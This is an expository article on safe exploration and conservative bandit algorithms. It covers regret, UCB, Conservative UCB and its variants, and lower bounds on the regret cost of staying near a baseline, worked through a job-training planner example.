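# Safe exploration and conservative bandits as formal models of cautious experimentation

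## Learning by trial, regret, and the guarantees a cautious learner can give

Safe exploration is the study, within statistics and machine learning, of how a decision-maker can learn by trying unfamiliar options while keeping the damage within a stated limit. Its simplest models are bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from the same list of options and sees how each choice turns out. A conservative bandit is a bandit problem in which the learner is guaranteed never to fall far behind some known, acceptable way of doing things. These guarantees are proved mathematically, and keeping them usually slows learning.

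*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reviews earlier work on problems where performance must stay reasonable, or safety limits must hold, during learning as well as after it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) from the rewards its own actions bring. García and Fernández observed that most ordinary exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". Some of the methods they survey change the learner's goal. For example, a learner that maximises its worst case will choose a policy that earns 310 every time over one that earns about 311 on average but only 44 in its worst case. Other methods keep the goal and change how the learner experiments, by giving it demonstrations or a teacher to consult. The winner of a 2009 helicopter-control contest, for instance, started from copies of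 controllers that already flew without error.

This literature mostly lacked theory. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) supplied some for a much simpler setting, introduced through a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns money from clicks on its website. Its manager suspects that another page design would earn more, but the company needs cash and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Standard bandit algorithms experiment "wildly" at first, so the manager is afraid to use them. The manager could test alternatives on a tenth of the traffic, but if the best two designs are close, finding the winner may take too long, and stopping early gives up part of the possible gain. Earlier algorithms could meet a revenue target at one fixed date, but Wu and colleagues wanted the limit to hold on every day before that date too. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware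 Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, extends the model to the case where nobody knows exactly how well the current policy performs.

### Options, rewards and regret

The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own unknown rate of payment, and must decide which to play next. In the general model, a learner chooses one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds, where T is called the horizon. Each arm has a mean reward between 0 and 1 that does not change over time or with the learner's choices. The learner receives the chosen arm's mean reward plus random noise, and does not see the rewards the other arms would have given in that round.

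Suppose a planner runs a job-training programme, the baseline, with a mean outcome (reward) of μ0 = 0.5. Of four alternative programmes, one has a mean of 0.6 and three have a mean of 0.4, but the planner does not know which is which. The planner will make 10,000 decisions, perhaps one for each group of trainees. These numbers come from a simulation by Wu and colleagues. The baseline gap Δ0, the amount by which the baseline falls short of the best option in each round, is 0.1.

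Regret measures how much the learner loses by not knowing the best option from the start. If μ* is the best mean and μ(t) is the mean of the option chosen in round t, then

Regret(T) = T·μ* − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

Equivalently, regret is the sum, over all options, of each option's gap to the best multiplied by the number of times the learner chose it. The formula uses means rather than noisy outcomes, so a lucky draw does not reduce regret. A planner who never experiments loses 0.1 a round and ends with a regret of 1,000. Sticking with one of the poor alternatives throughout would give a regret of 2,000. Refusing to experiment therefore also produces regret, which grows for as long as the refusal lasts.

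An obvious method is to try everything once and from then on choose whatever has the best average so far. It fails, and the lecture slides *Multi-Armed Bandits* give a formula that shows how badly. Suppose there are only two options, each of which either succeeds (1) or fails (0), with success rates μ1 > μ2. With probability (1 − μ1)·μ2 the better option fails on its single trial and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is then stuck at zero while the other's stays above zero forever, so the learner never goes back. The regret is therefore at least

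(1 − μ1)·μ2·(μ1 − μ2)·(T − 1).

With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this happens one time in five, and the expected loss is at least 0.02 a round, or about 200 over 10,000 rounds, growing in proportion to T. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and soon discovers the mistake, but one that underrates an option stops choosing it and never finds out. So to do well in the long run, a learner must sometimes choose an option that currently looks worse.

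### Confidence intervals and the upper-bound rule

How often it should do so depends on how much it knows about each option. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of n trials typically differs from the true mean by about 1/√n. After 100 trials the typical error is 0.1, as large as the difference between the planner's best programme and the current one. Halving the error takes four times as many trials. A confidence interval is a range around the average, based on this error and wide enough to contain the true mean with some chosen high probability.

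The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, tells the learner to choose the option whose interval reaches highest. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985 and give each option the score

average so far + √(2·log(T²/p) / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has tried the option and p is a small permitted probability of error. An option can score highly because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it. If it really is good, choosing it pays. If it isn't, the new trial narrows the interval, the score tends to fall, and the learner moves on. An underrated option gets another chance this way, because its interval stays wide while the others shrink.

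The proof considers the case where every interval contains its true mean, so the best option's score is never below μ*. An option whose mean is lower by a gap Δ can then be chosen only while its own score is at least μ*, and Chen and colleagues show that this stops after about 8·log(T²/p)/Δ² trials of that option. Each trial adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 8·log(T²/p)/Δ. Options that are only slightly worse take longest to rule out, but each trial of them adds little regret. The hardest case is an intermediate gap of around √(K/T), which is large enough to add substantial regret over the whole horizon but too small to detect reliably before the end.

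That case gives a worst-case regret of order √(KT). UCB attains this rate up to a logarithmic factor, which refined versions remove, and no algorithm can improve on the rate in the worst case. If the horizon becomes four times as long, the total regret doubles, so the average loss per round halves. For the planner, √(KT) is about 224. The rate describes how regret grows, but it is a poor forecast for any particular problem. With its constant and logarithm included, the bound that Chen and colleagues prove exceeds 7,000 here, although no learner in this example could lose more than 2,000.

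The rate also doesn't show when the losses occur. UCB gives an untried option an infinite score, so the learner first tries each of the five programmes once. With p = 0.01, even an option tried 20 times has an interval reaching about 1.5 above its average, while no two of the true means differ by more than 0.2. The learner therefore spreads the first hundred or so rounds almost evenly over the five programmes, with a mean outcome near 0.46, or 8% below the baseline. This loss is mild only because the bad programmes are mildly bad. If their means had been 0.1, the learner would have made the same first pass through the five, with a mean outcome of 0.28.

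Regret doesn't take the baseline into account, and it counts a loss in the first week the same as a loss in the last. That is why UCB experiments so freely at the start and why Zonlex's manager is right to worry.

### When an action changes the situation

In a bandit problem, the learner's actions don't affect what it can do later. In a Markov decision process (MDP), they can. An MDP has a set of states, which describe the learner's possible situations, and a set of actions. In each state, each action yields a reward and determines the probability of moving to each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Chen and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where the state is the patient's condition and the action is the choice of medicine. The learner looks for the policy with the greatest total reward over time, usually counting later rewards for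 somewhat less than earlier ones. A bandit problem is an MDP with a single state. When there are more states, an action can yield a high reward now but lead to a state from which every future reward is low.

### Four guarantees

"Do no serious harm while learning" can mean several things, and the literature has made at least four of them precise.

| Guarantee | What the learner promises | What it forbids that the others can allow |
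|---|---|---|
| A fraction of the baseline's cumulative reward | At every moment, total reward so far is at least (1−α) times what the baseline would have earned | A deep shortfall in the early rounds, even if the learner would later make it up |
| A nearly constant total loss against the baseline | The total shortfall stays roughly the same size, however long the learner runs | A small shortfall in every round that never ends |
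| A limit in every round | Expected harm stays below a set level each time the learner acts | One very harmful round, however good the earlier ones were |
| No irreversible harm | The learner avoids actions whose damage it cannot undo | A step that closes off the future, even one that pays well today |

The first row is the conservative constraint of Wu and colleagues. The caution level, α, is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up, and Zonlex's limit corresponds to α = 0.1. For the planner, this means the average reward up to any round must be at least 0.45. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, stays within the limit by returning to the baseline whenever a trial might break it. But the permitted loss grows with time, from 500 after 10,000 rounds to 5,000 after 100,000, so a learner could earn 10% less than the baseline forever without violating the constraint.

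An additive baseline guarantee rules that out. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) requires the expected total loss against the baseline to stay bounded, or to grow no faster than a power of log T. Ordinary low regret is not enough, since it only bounds that loss at order √T. The additive guarantee is looser at the start, however. With a fixed allowance of 20, the planner could earn nothing for the first 40 rounds, which would break the 10% rule in round one. The additive guarantee also limits only the average loss over many possible runs, whereas the conservative constraint can hold with high probability throughout a single run.

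Unlike both of these, a stage-wise constraint does not let good rounds offset bad ones. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) give each option a harm as well as a reward, both unknown at first, like a drug that relieves a symptom and has side effects. The expected harm must stay under a limit in every round. Because the limit applies from the first round, the learner has to know at least one safe option before it begins. The limit covers only expected harm, so the actual harm in a round can still exceed it. And if harm and reward are separate quantities, a learner can stay within the limit while earning far less reward than the baseline.

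The limit can also apply to reward itself. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least (1−α) times the baseline's. This is stricter than the cumulative conservative constraint, because a learner that meets the limit in every round also meets it in total. With α = 0.1, the minimum is 0.45 per round, so the planner could never try the programmes with an expected reward of 0.4. The cumulative constraint allows such trials once the planner has accumulated enough reward above the minimum to offset them.

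The last guarantee needs an MDP, because in a bandit problem every option stays available in every round. Suppose the planner replaces the current programme with one that closes the training colleges, and the teachers leave for other work. The new programme might score 0.6 in its first round and satisfy every rule about reward and harm. But if it later performs badly, the planner can't return to the old programme, and a cautious learner's other guarantees depend on being able to return.

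## Keeping a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned

Returning to the baseline also lets a learner under the conservative constraint experiment, because each round on the baseline earns a little more than the constraint requires, and this surplus can offset losses from experiments.

### The constraint and the exploration budget

Wu and colleagues state the constraint in terms of the mean rewards of the options that the learner has chosen. For every round t from 1 to T,

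μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ0·t.

The right-hand side is a floor that rises by the same amount each round. For the planner with the job-training programmes, where μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it rises by 0.45. The exploration budget is the distance between the learner's total and the floor:

Budget(t) = μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) − (1 − α)·μ0·t.

The constraint holds as long as the budget never drops below zero. A round on the baseline adds αμ0, which is 0.05 here. A round on the programme with a mean of 0.6 adds 0.15, and a round on one of the programmes with a mean of 0.4 subtracts 0.05.

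The rule applies for every round, which makes it stricter than a rule checked only at the end of the 10,000 rounds. If only the final total counted, the planner could run programmes worth nothing for the first 1,000 rounds, switch to the baseline for the other 9,000, and finish with 4,500, which is exactly the floor. That planner would breach the actual rule from the first round. The stricter rule suits anyone who, like Zonlex, could go bust before the end. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the paper, added that bad service early on could also ruin a company.

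*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies a middle course, in which a manager checks the total only at fixed dates, such as every few days. The learner can experiment freely after one check as long as it recovers before the next. The paper proves that as the checks become rarer, regret approaches that of a learner with no constraint.

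### Saving up before experimenting

The crudest way to obey the rule is to run the baseline until its earnings cover the floor for the whole horizon. After 9,000 rounds the planner has earned 4,500, enough to cover the floor up to round 10,000, and can try any programme in the last 1,000 rounds. This is safe but nearly useless, because by the time the planner finds the best programme, few rounds are left to run it.

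BudgetFirst, which Wu and colleagues describe as the naive approach, saves less. It relies on R, the worst-case regret of UCB. With high probability, UCB never falls more than R behind the best option, and so never more than R behind the baseline. The learner therefore plays the baseline until its budget reaches R, then runs UCB without further checks.

It saves αμ0 per round, so it needs R/(αμ0) rounds to save R. R is of order √(KT). If we ignore constants and logarithms, R is 224 for the planner, so the wait is about 4,500 rounds, nearly half the horizon. The full bound that Chen and colleagues prove for UCB is above 7,000 here. With that value of R, the wait would be more than 140,000 rounds and the planner would never experiment.

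Each of those waiting rounds adds the baseline gap to the regret. When the baseline is far below the best option, the total regret is of order √(KT)/(αμ0), which in the planner's case is 20 times the ordinary regret. BudgetFirst's regret is this high because it plays the baseline until it has enough budget to cover the worst possible loss over the entire horizon, and those rounds give no information about the alternatives.

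### Conservative UCB

The main algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, spends its budget as it goes. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the mean of every option. The lower end is never below zero, because no mean is negative. If the learner already knows μ0, the baseline's interval is a single point.
2. It finds the option whose interval reaches highest, which is the one ordinary UCB would choose.
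3. It estimates what the budget would be after trying that option, using the lower end of the interval for the new trial and for every past trial, and subtracting the floor.
4. If this pessimistic estimate is zero or more, it tries the option. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

So the learner chooses which option to try using optimistic estimates of the means, then checks a pessimistic estimate of the budget before trying it. All the intervals contain the true means with probability at least 1 − p, where p is a small error probability that the user sets. When they all do, the true budget is never below the estimate, and the constraint holds in every round.

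At the start the planner knows nothing about the four alternative programmes, so the lower end of each one's confidence interval is zero. In the worst case, trying one would add nothing to the total while the floor rises by 0.45. Nine baseline rounds build up a surplus of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 over the floor, so the first trial takes place in round 10. Most of that wait comes from not knowing the programme's yield. If the planner had known it was 0.4, the trial would have used only 0.05 of surplus, which one baseline round provides.

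That ignorance lasts for quite a while. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 and p is 1/10,000. Even with the tighter of their two kinds of interval, the best programme typically needs about 50 trials before the lower end of its interval rises above zero. Until then each trial takes the full 0.45 from the budget, and the planner runs the baseline nine rounds in ten for more than 1,000 rounds. The planner later gets back some of that budget, because step 3 revalues all the past trials whenever the intervals change. Once it is clear that a programme yields 0.6, running it builds the budget three times as fast as running the baseline, and the planner no longer has to fall back on the baseline.

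All of this concerns mean rewards. Another of the ICML reviewers reasonably objected that a manager who needs a certain amount of cash should care about the money that actually comes in. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) puts the constraint on the rewards the learner actually receives. Its algorithm, GenCB, allows for the next trial giving no reward, but counts the rewards that past trials actually gave.

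Suppose each trial earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The planner still waits nine rounds before the first trial. If it succeeds, the budget rises by 0.55 and the planner can run another trial immediately. If it fails, the planner waits nine more rounds. The guarantee then holds with certainty, but it would not if rewards could be negative or if the baseline's rewards could vary without a known limit. In experiments with between 24 and 144 alternatives, Du and colleagues found that GenCB played the baseline less than Conservative UCB did and had much lower regret.

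### What the caution costs

Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − p, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(KT) + K/(αμ0),

where each term also carries a logarithmic factor. The left-hand term is the regret of ordinary UCB and the other is the cost of the constraint. With constants and logarithms left out, the planner's two terms are 224 and 100, against roughly 4,500 for BudgetFirst. As the horizon lengthens, the whole of BudgetFirst's regret grows as fast as the ordinary term, but the extra term grows only through its logarithm.

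The proof shows why the constraint adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it. The learner falls back on the baseline only when the estimated budget is too small. So when it does this for the last time, all the earlier baseline rounds, at αμ0 each, have added less to the budget than the trials appeared to have used up. UCB drops an option that is worse than the best by a gap Δ after about 4L/Δ² trials, where L is the logarithmic factor, and those trials reduce the estimated budget by at most about 6L/Δ. Adding up these reductions across the options and dividing by αμ0 limits the number of baseline rounds.

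Each of those rounds adds the baseline gap, Δ0, to the regret. A poorer baseline has a larger Δ0, which increases the regret per round but also makes it easier to find something better, so the learner needs fewer rounds on the baseline. In the worst case the two effects cancel, which is why Δ0 does not appear in the extra term. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of this order in the worst case.

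Halving α doubles the extra term. As with ordinary UCB, the bound is a poor forecast. With the constants included, the extra term alone is more than 5,000 for the planner, who would lose only 1,000 by never experimenting.

So far the learner has known μ0. If the baseline is new, or nobody has measured it carefully, the floor is uncertain. Wu and colleagues handle this by giving the baseline a confidence interval like any other option. When the baseline rounds alone have earned less than the floor, the learner calculates the shortfall using the upper end of that interval, the highest plausible value of μ0. If the learner has used the baseline in at least 90% of rounds, it doesn't need this estimate, because those rounds meet the floor whatever μ0 is. The regret bound keeps the same form, but a constant in it rises from 6 to 7.

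### How the algorithms did in simulation

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on the planner's five programmes, averaging about 4,000 simulated runs per plotted point. In the first experiment, they fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. Conservative UCB's regret was well above ordinary UCB's when α was close to zero, and the difference shrank as α increased and the constraint loosened. In the second, they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the horizon. Over long horizons, Conservative UCB did nearly as well per round as ordinary UCB. Having to learn μ0 made relatively little difference in either experiment.

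They also ran Unbalanced MOSS, which Tor Lattimore, a co-author of the paper, had introduced in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015). It lets the user set a separate limit on the regret against each option, and so guarantee low regret against the baseline by allowing more against the others. In Lattimore's test, with two options and 5,000 rounds, it beat standard MOSS when the favoured option was the better one and did worse when it wasn't.

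The algorithm had significantly lower regret than Conservative UCB, but only because it explored early, when it had no budget, and so broke the constraint in the early rounds. It applies the constraint only to the expected total at the end of the horizon, and it has to know μ0 in advance. The comparison therefore measures how much regret is added in practice by requiring the constraint to hold in every round. In the worst case this requirement adds none, since the lower bound of Wu and colleagues is just as high for a learner who only has to meet the floor at the end.

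To separate the regret caused by the constraint from the regret caused by Conservative UCB's pessimism about the unknown means, Garcelon and colleagues simulated an "oracle" version that checks the true budget instead of an estimate. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB, while the real Conservative UCB did much worse. In their simulation, then, the constraint itself added little regret, and most of the extra regret came from the learner not knowing how close it was to the limit.

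The planner's problem is similar. The four alternative programmes have means that average 0.45, exactly what the floor requires, so a planner who tried them all equally often, starting with the good one, would never break the rule. Conservative UCB isn't given these means, so it has to allow for programmes that yield nothing, although this example has none.

Garcelon and colleagues changed Conservative UCB in two ways. First, they estimate past earnings from the rewards the learner received, minus a margin for luck, which is often less pessimistic than summing the lower confidence bounds. Second, when the most promising option fails the test, their learner tries the most promising option that passes, whereas Conservative UCB returns to the baseline. An ICML reviewer had asked Wu and colleagues why their algorithm didn't try other options first. The new version did better in simulations and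 on real data, although its proven regret bound is only of the same order as the old one.

### When options share features

Conservative UCB learns about each option separately, which is impractical when there are thousands of them. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each option by a list of d numbers, its features. For a training programme, these might be its length, its class size and the share of time trainees spend in a workplace. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, with the same unknown weights for every option, so a trial of one programme also gives information about the others. The features and the baseline can change from round to round, for instance when a different group of trainees arrives.

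The CLUCB algorithm keeps a set of weights that are plausible given the results so far. It picks the option that would do best under the most favourable weights in the set. Then it recalculates the total for all its past trials and the new one under the least favourable weights, and tries the option only if that total plus the known earnings from baseline rounds still meets the floor.

Kazerouni and colleagues proved that, as long as the true weights stay in the plausible set, CLUCB falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times, however long it runs. If the weights were known, each trial would add at least αμ0 to the learner's margin above the floor. The allowance for uncertainty about the weights grows only roughly like √m after m trials, because each trial narrows the plausible set. The margin grows in proportion to m, so it eventually overtakes the allowance, and after that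 point the learner can always experiment. The limit on the number of baseline rounds can still be large, because it grows with the square of the number of features and, if the baseline might be close to the best option, with 1/α².

This apparent improvement on Wu and colleagues, whose extra term contains a logarithm of the horizon T, depends partly on how the limit is written. Du and colleagues point out that CLUCB's limit depends on the permitted error probability, which researchers usually set to 1/T, and this brings the logarithm back. GenCB's extra regret is independent of the horizon, on average over runs.

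In simulations with 100 options, four features and the tenth-best option as the baseline, CLUCB chose the baseline at first and then caught up with the unconstrained algorithm. It caught up sooner when α was larger. Over the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in a significant share of rounds, most often when α was small.

A version called CLUCB2 handles a baseline of unknown quality by using a low estimate for the trials and a high one for the baseline. Cheng showed that this can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the learner knows only that the baseline yields between 0.4 and 0.6, and that another programme is identical to it. With α = 0.1, the low estimate for the programme is 0.4 and the high estimate for the floor is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the programme fails the test. Yet it can't fall below the floor, because it yields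 the same as the baseline and the floor is only 90% of that. Cheng's method directly bounds the difference between the programme and the baseline, and it rechecks old decisions as new evidence comes in.

In one simulated setting, with α = 0.05 and 20 past observations of varied options, a test modelled on CLUCB2 sent the learner back to the baseline in 82% of rounds, and Cheng's full method did so in 0.5%. When all 20 observations were of the baseline, the figures were 84% and 12%. A long record of the current policy helps set the floor, but it contains little evidence about other policies. Cheng also allows the learner to start with a reserve. A reserve of 0.45 would let the planner try a new programme in the first round, but it would weaken the guarantee by that amount.

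Other recent work reduces how much each learner has to experiment. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025), N learners in a network pool their results, which cuts regret by a factor of about √N. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) considers many related tasks whose unknown weights have a common structure, so each task needs less data of its own. Both papers require the learner to stay above the floor in every round, so it can't use earlier surpluses to cover a later shortfall.

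### Spending a good run on a bad stretch

The cumulative constraint lets the learner save without limit, so a better record permits a worse failure later. Suppose the planner has found the 0.6 programme and run it for 1,000 rounds. The total is 600 and the floor is 450, which leaves a budget of 150. A programme that yields nothing uses up 0.45 of the budget each round, so the planner could now run one for 333 rounds in a row. If each round is a group of trainees, 333 groups in succession would get nothing from their training. If the planner had stayed on the baseline for the same 1,000 rounds, the constraint would allow only 111 such groups.

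Conservative UCB would probably not do this badly with a single programme. If the programme's mean is fixed at zero, the algorithm will drop it after at most about 200 trials, and usually far sooner. But that protection comes from how UCB discards bad options, not from the guarantee. If new programmes keep arriving, the surplus from the good programme can offset a run of failures among the new ones.

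*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) addresses the same weakness in a related problem, where a learner has to keep the cost of its actions within a budget. If the cost alternates between slightly above and slightly below the limit, the running total looks fine even though the learner exceeds the limit in half of all rounds. The paper's algorithm therefore adds up only the excesses. In tests on choosing controllers for a simulated drone and a simulated building, its total excess was six to nine times smaller than that of methods that let rounds below the limit offset rounds above it.

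On this measure the planner's 333 empty rounds would count as a shortfall of 150, however good the previous 1,000 had been. But the trial in round 10 might also count as a shortfall, even though the planner had built up budget for it over nine rounds. The exploration budget comes entirely from letting good rounds offset bad ones. Without any offsetting, the planner could never try a programme that might fall below the floor, which at the start includes every alternative. Pandit and colleagues avoid this by letting the total excess grow slowly, roughly like √T, but they no longer guarantee that the planner is never in deficit. A planner who wanted to keep that guarantee could instead cap the budget, which Conservative UCB does not do. With a cap of 4.5, no run of worthless rounds could last longer than ten.

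## How much regret the guarantee costs, and when it costs nothing

The part of Conservative UCB's extra regret that no algorithm can avoid depends on the caution level, the baseline and the horizon.

### Why some extra regret is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues proved that for any learner who keeps to the conservative constraint, there is at least one problem on which the expected regret is no smaller than the larger of

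√(KT)/7.2 and K/(51.5·αμ0).

K counts only the alternatives to the baseline here, and μ0 must not be too close to 0 or 1.

The proof works because a very cautious learner can't try every option often enough to recognise a good one. Suppose the planner with the job-training programmes sets α = 0.001. Over 10,000 rounds the baseline would earn 5,000, so the planner may fall short of it by 5 in total. Suppose also that the four alternatives all seem to have means of 0.3, but one of them might really have a mean of 0.7. With noise as large as in the earlier simulations, the proof requires more than about six trials of each programme to tell the two cases apart. Each trial of a 0.3 programme loses 0.2 against the baseline, so six and a quarter trials of all four would lose the full 5 allowed. A planner who keeps to the rule must therefore try at least one programme too few times. If that is the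 good one, the planner may never find it, and will then earn at least 0.2 less than it would have given in nearly every round. By the bound, the expected regret in such a case is at least 155.

This bound covers the least favourable baseline gap, so it doesn't show how the cost changes with the quality of the baseline. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, proved a sharper one. Over a long enough horizon, the worst-case regret is at least of order

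√(KT) + KΔ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)).

The term on the right is the earlier K/(αμ0) multiplied by Δ0/(αμ0 + Δ0), a fraction between 0 and 1. In the problems that Wu and colleagues used to prove their extra term, this fraction is above 0.9, so the two bounds are nearly equal. For the planner, with Δ0 = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the fraction is two-thirds.

### How much a learner has to save

The new term comes from working out how large an exploration budget the learner needs:

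1. Over n rounds of exploring, a learner can fall behind the best option by up to about C√n. In an ordinary bandit problem C is √K, and no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.
2. The learner doesn't have to keep up with the best option, only with the floor. The best option earns μ0 + Δ0 a round and the floor rises by (1 − α)μ0, so the floor allows a slack of Δ0 + αμ0 a round. After n rounds of exploring, the learner is therefore up to C√n − (Δ0 + αμ0)n below the floor.
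3. This shortfall grows at first, because √n rises steeply when n is small. It peaks at C²/(4(Δ0 + αμ0)), then shrinks and becomes a surplus. The peak is the budget the learner needs. Yang and colleagues drop the 4, since they only want the order of magnitude.
4. Each baseline round adds αμ0 to the budget, so the learner needs about C²/(αμ0(Δ0 + αμ0)) of them.
5. Each of those rounds adds Δ0 to the regret. Multiplying by Δ0 and replacing C² with K gives the extra term.

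A learner who plays the baseline less often than this can't make up the shortfall in the worst case, and one who plays it more often has at least this much regret from the baseline rounds alone.

For the planner with K = 5 and α = 0.1, as before, the slack is 0.15 a round. The shortfall √(5n) − 0.15n peaks at about 8 after 56 rounds of exploring and is gone by round 222. A longer horizon doesn't raise the peak, which is why the extra term doesn't contain T.

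The same calculation leads to a simple algorithm, which Yang and colleagues call Budget-Exploration. It plays the baseline for the number of rounds in step 4, then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm without further checks. Its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm is BudgetFirst with a smaller reserve, which the planner builds up in about 670 rounds instead of about 4,500.

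However, the learner has to know Δ0, and a planner who knew how far the current programme fell short of the best one would already know a good deal about the alternatives. Yang and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that doesn't need Δ0. It checks a pessimistic estimate of the budget, much as Conservative UCB does, and its regret bound is of the same order, again up to logarithmic factors. Their method also gives lower bounds for linear bandits and MDPs, with a different value of C.

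### What the planner pays

The table applies these formulas to the planner, leaving out constants and logarithms. The ordinary regret, √(KT), is about 224 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,000 for never experimenting.

| Caution level α | Budget needed | Added per baseline round | Baseline rounds needed | Extra regret over 10,000 rounds | Horizon at which experimenting starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
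| 0.2 | 25 | 0.1 | 250 | 25 | 750 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 0.05 | 670 | 67 | 1,170 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.025 | 1,600 | 160 | 2,100 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 0.005 | 9,500 | 950 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.0005 | 99,500 | 1,000 (on the baseline throughout) | 100,000 |

The last column accounts for the regret from learning. Over m rounds, unconstrained learning has regret of up to about √(5m), and staying on the baseline has regret of 0.1m. The two are equal at 500 rounds, so the planner needs about 500 rounds of unconstrained exploration, in addition to the baseline rounds, before experimenting beats staying on the baseline.

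As the rule gets stricter, the budget the planner needs only doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but the planner takes much longer to build it up. At α = 0.1 the added regret is modest. At α = 0.01 the planner plays the baseline in about 9,500 of the 10,000 rounds and gains almost nothing from experimenting in the rest.

At α = 0.001 the planner would need ten times as many baseline rounds as the horizon contains. With Conservative UCB, each early trial would require 999 baseline rounds to maintain the guarantee. That allows about ten trials, or two or three for each alternative, which is far too few to tell a mean of 0.6 from one of 0.4. The guarantee holds, but the planner learns almost nothing, stays on the baseline in nearly every round, and has a regret of about 1,000.

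The extra regret stays fixed as the horizon grows, so it becomes a smaller share of the total. At α = 0.1 it is 67 whether the planner has 10,000 rounds or a million, while the ordinary regret rises from 224 to 2,236. In simulations by Du and colleagues, the gap between GenCB and the unconstrained algorithm also stayed constant as the horizon grew. Their regret bound contains the same factor, Δ0/(αμ0(Δ0 + αμ0)), multiplied by a sum that is larger when the options are close to the best one.

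A longer horizon stops helping if the planner lowers α in proportion. Wu and colleagues point out that when α is about 1/T, the total permitted loss stays constant however long the learner runs. With α = 0.0001 and 10,000 rounds, the planner may lose 0.5 in total, which is the loss from running a programme that yields nothing for one round.

### When the baseline is already the best option

If Δ0 is zero, the baseline is the best programme and the extra term is zero. The planner may still have to run the baseline for many rounds, but doing so adds no regret. The ordinary regret from learning remains, because the planner doesn't know that the baseline is best and has to try the others to find out. So a planner who suspects that the current programme is hard to beat gives up very little by adding the guarantee.

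The guarantee also adds little regret when the baseline is merely close to the best. Suppose the current programme had a mean of 0.59 instead of 0.5. At α = 0.1 the extra regret would be about 12. But there would be much less to gain from experimenting, since never experimenting would lose only 100 over the whole horizon. On the same rough figures, it would take more than 50,000 rounds before experimenting did better than never experimenting.

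The guarantee can also add less regret when the alternatives are worse. Wu and colleagues proved a bound for Conservative UCB in which the extra regret from a clearly poor option is proportional to the baseline's gap from the best option divided by the poor option's own gap. For the planner's three poor programmes, this ratio is 0.1/0.2, or a half. If their means were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the ratio would fall to a fifth, because the learner would need far fewer trials to rule them out.

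### Ways to lower the cost

The planner can reduce the extra regret by choosing a larger α. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the extra regret from 950 to 67, but it also raises the loss the rule permits over 10,000 rounds from 50 to 500. A better baseline also reduces the extra regret, if the planner can find one without experimenting.

When there are many options, structure among them can shrink the extra term. If a weighted sum of d features determines each option's reward, d² replaces K in that term. With 1,000 programmes described by four features, the term would be as large as if there were only 16 programmes. If the weighted sum is wrong, the learner may misjudge its own budget, and the guarantee may fail.

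The planner could also agree to checks only at set dates. The checkpoint algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues allows a trial if playing the baseline afterwards would still meet the floor at the next check. Suppose α = 0.1 and the checks come every 1,000 rounds. The first check requires a total of 450, which the baseline earns in 900 rounds. The planner can therefore try anything in the first 100 rounds, whereas the every-round rule delays the first trial until round 10. When the checks are far enough apart, the extra term in the regret bound disappears.

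Over long horizons, the lower bound of Wu and colleagues does not rule out using checkpoints to remove the extra regret, even though it applies to a learner whose total is checked only at the end. The bound is the larger of two terms. If we ignore constants, √(KT) is the larger once T exceeds K/(αμ0)², which is 2,000 rounds for the planner at α = 0.1.

It is less clear how far apart the checks must be. The theorem's constants would require billions of rounds between checks in the planner's case, but much shorter gaps helped in simulations. Garcelon and colleagues ran one test on real ratings of 40 jokes, in which the algorithm had to learn a new user's taste with α = 0.01. Over 100,000 rounds, its regret moved towards that of the unconstrained algorithm as the gap between checks increased from 5,000 to 12,000 rounds. In another test, with ten options and 20,000 rounds, some difference remained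 even with a single check at the end, because the algorithm still relied on pessimistic estimates.

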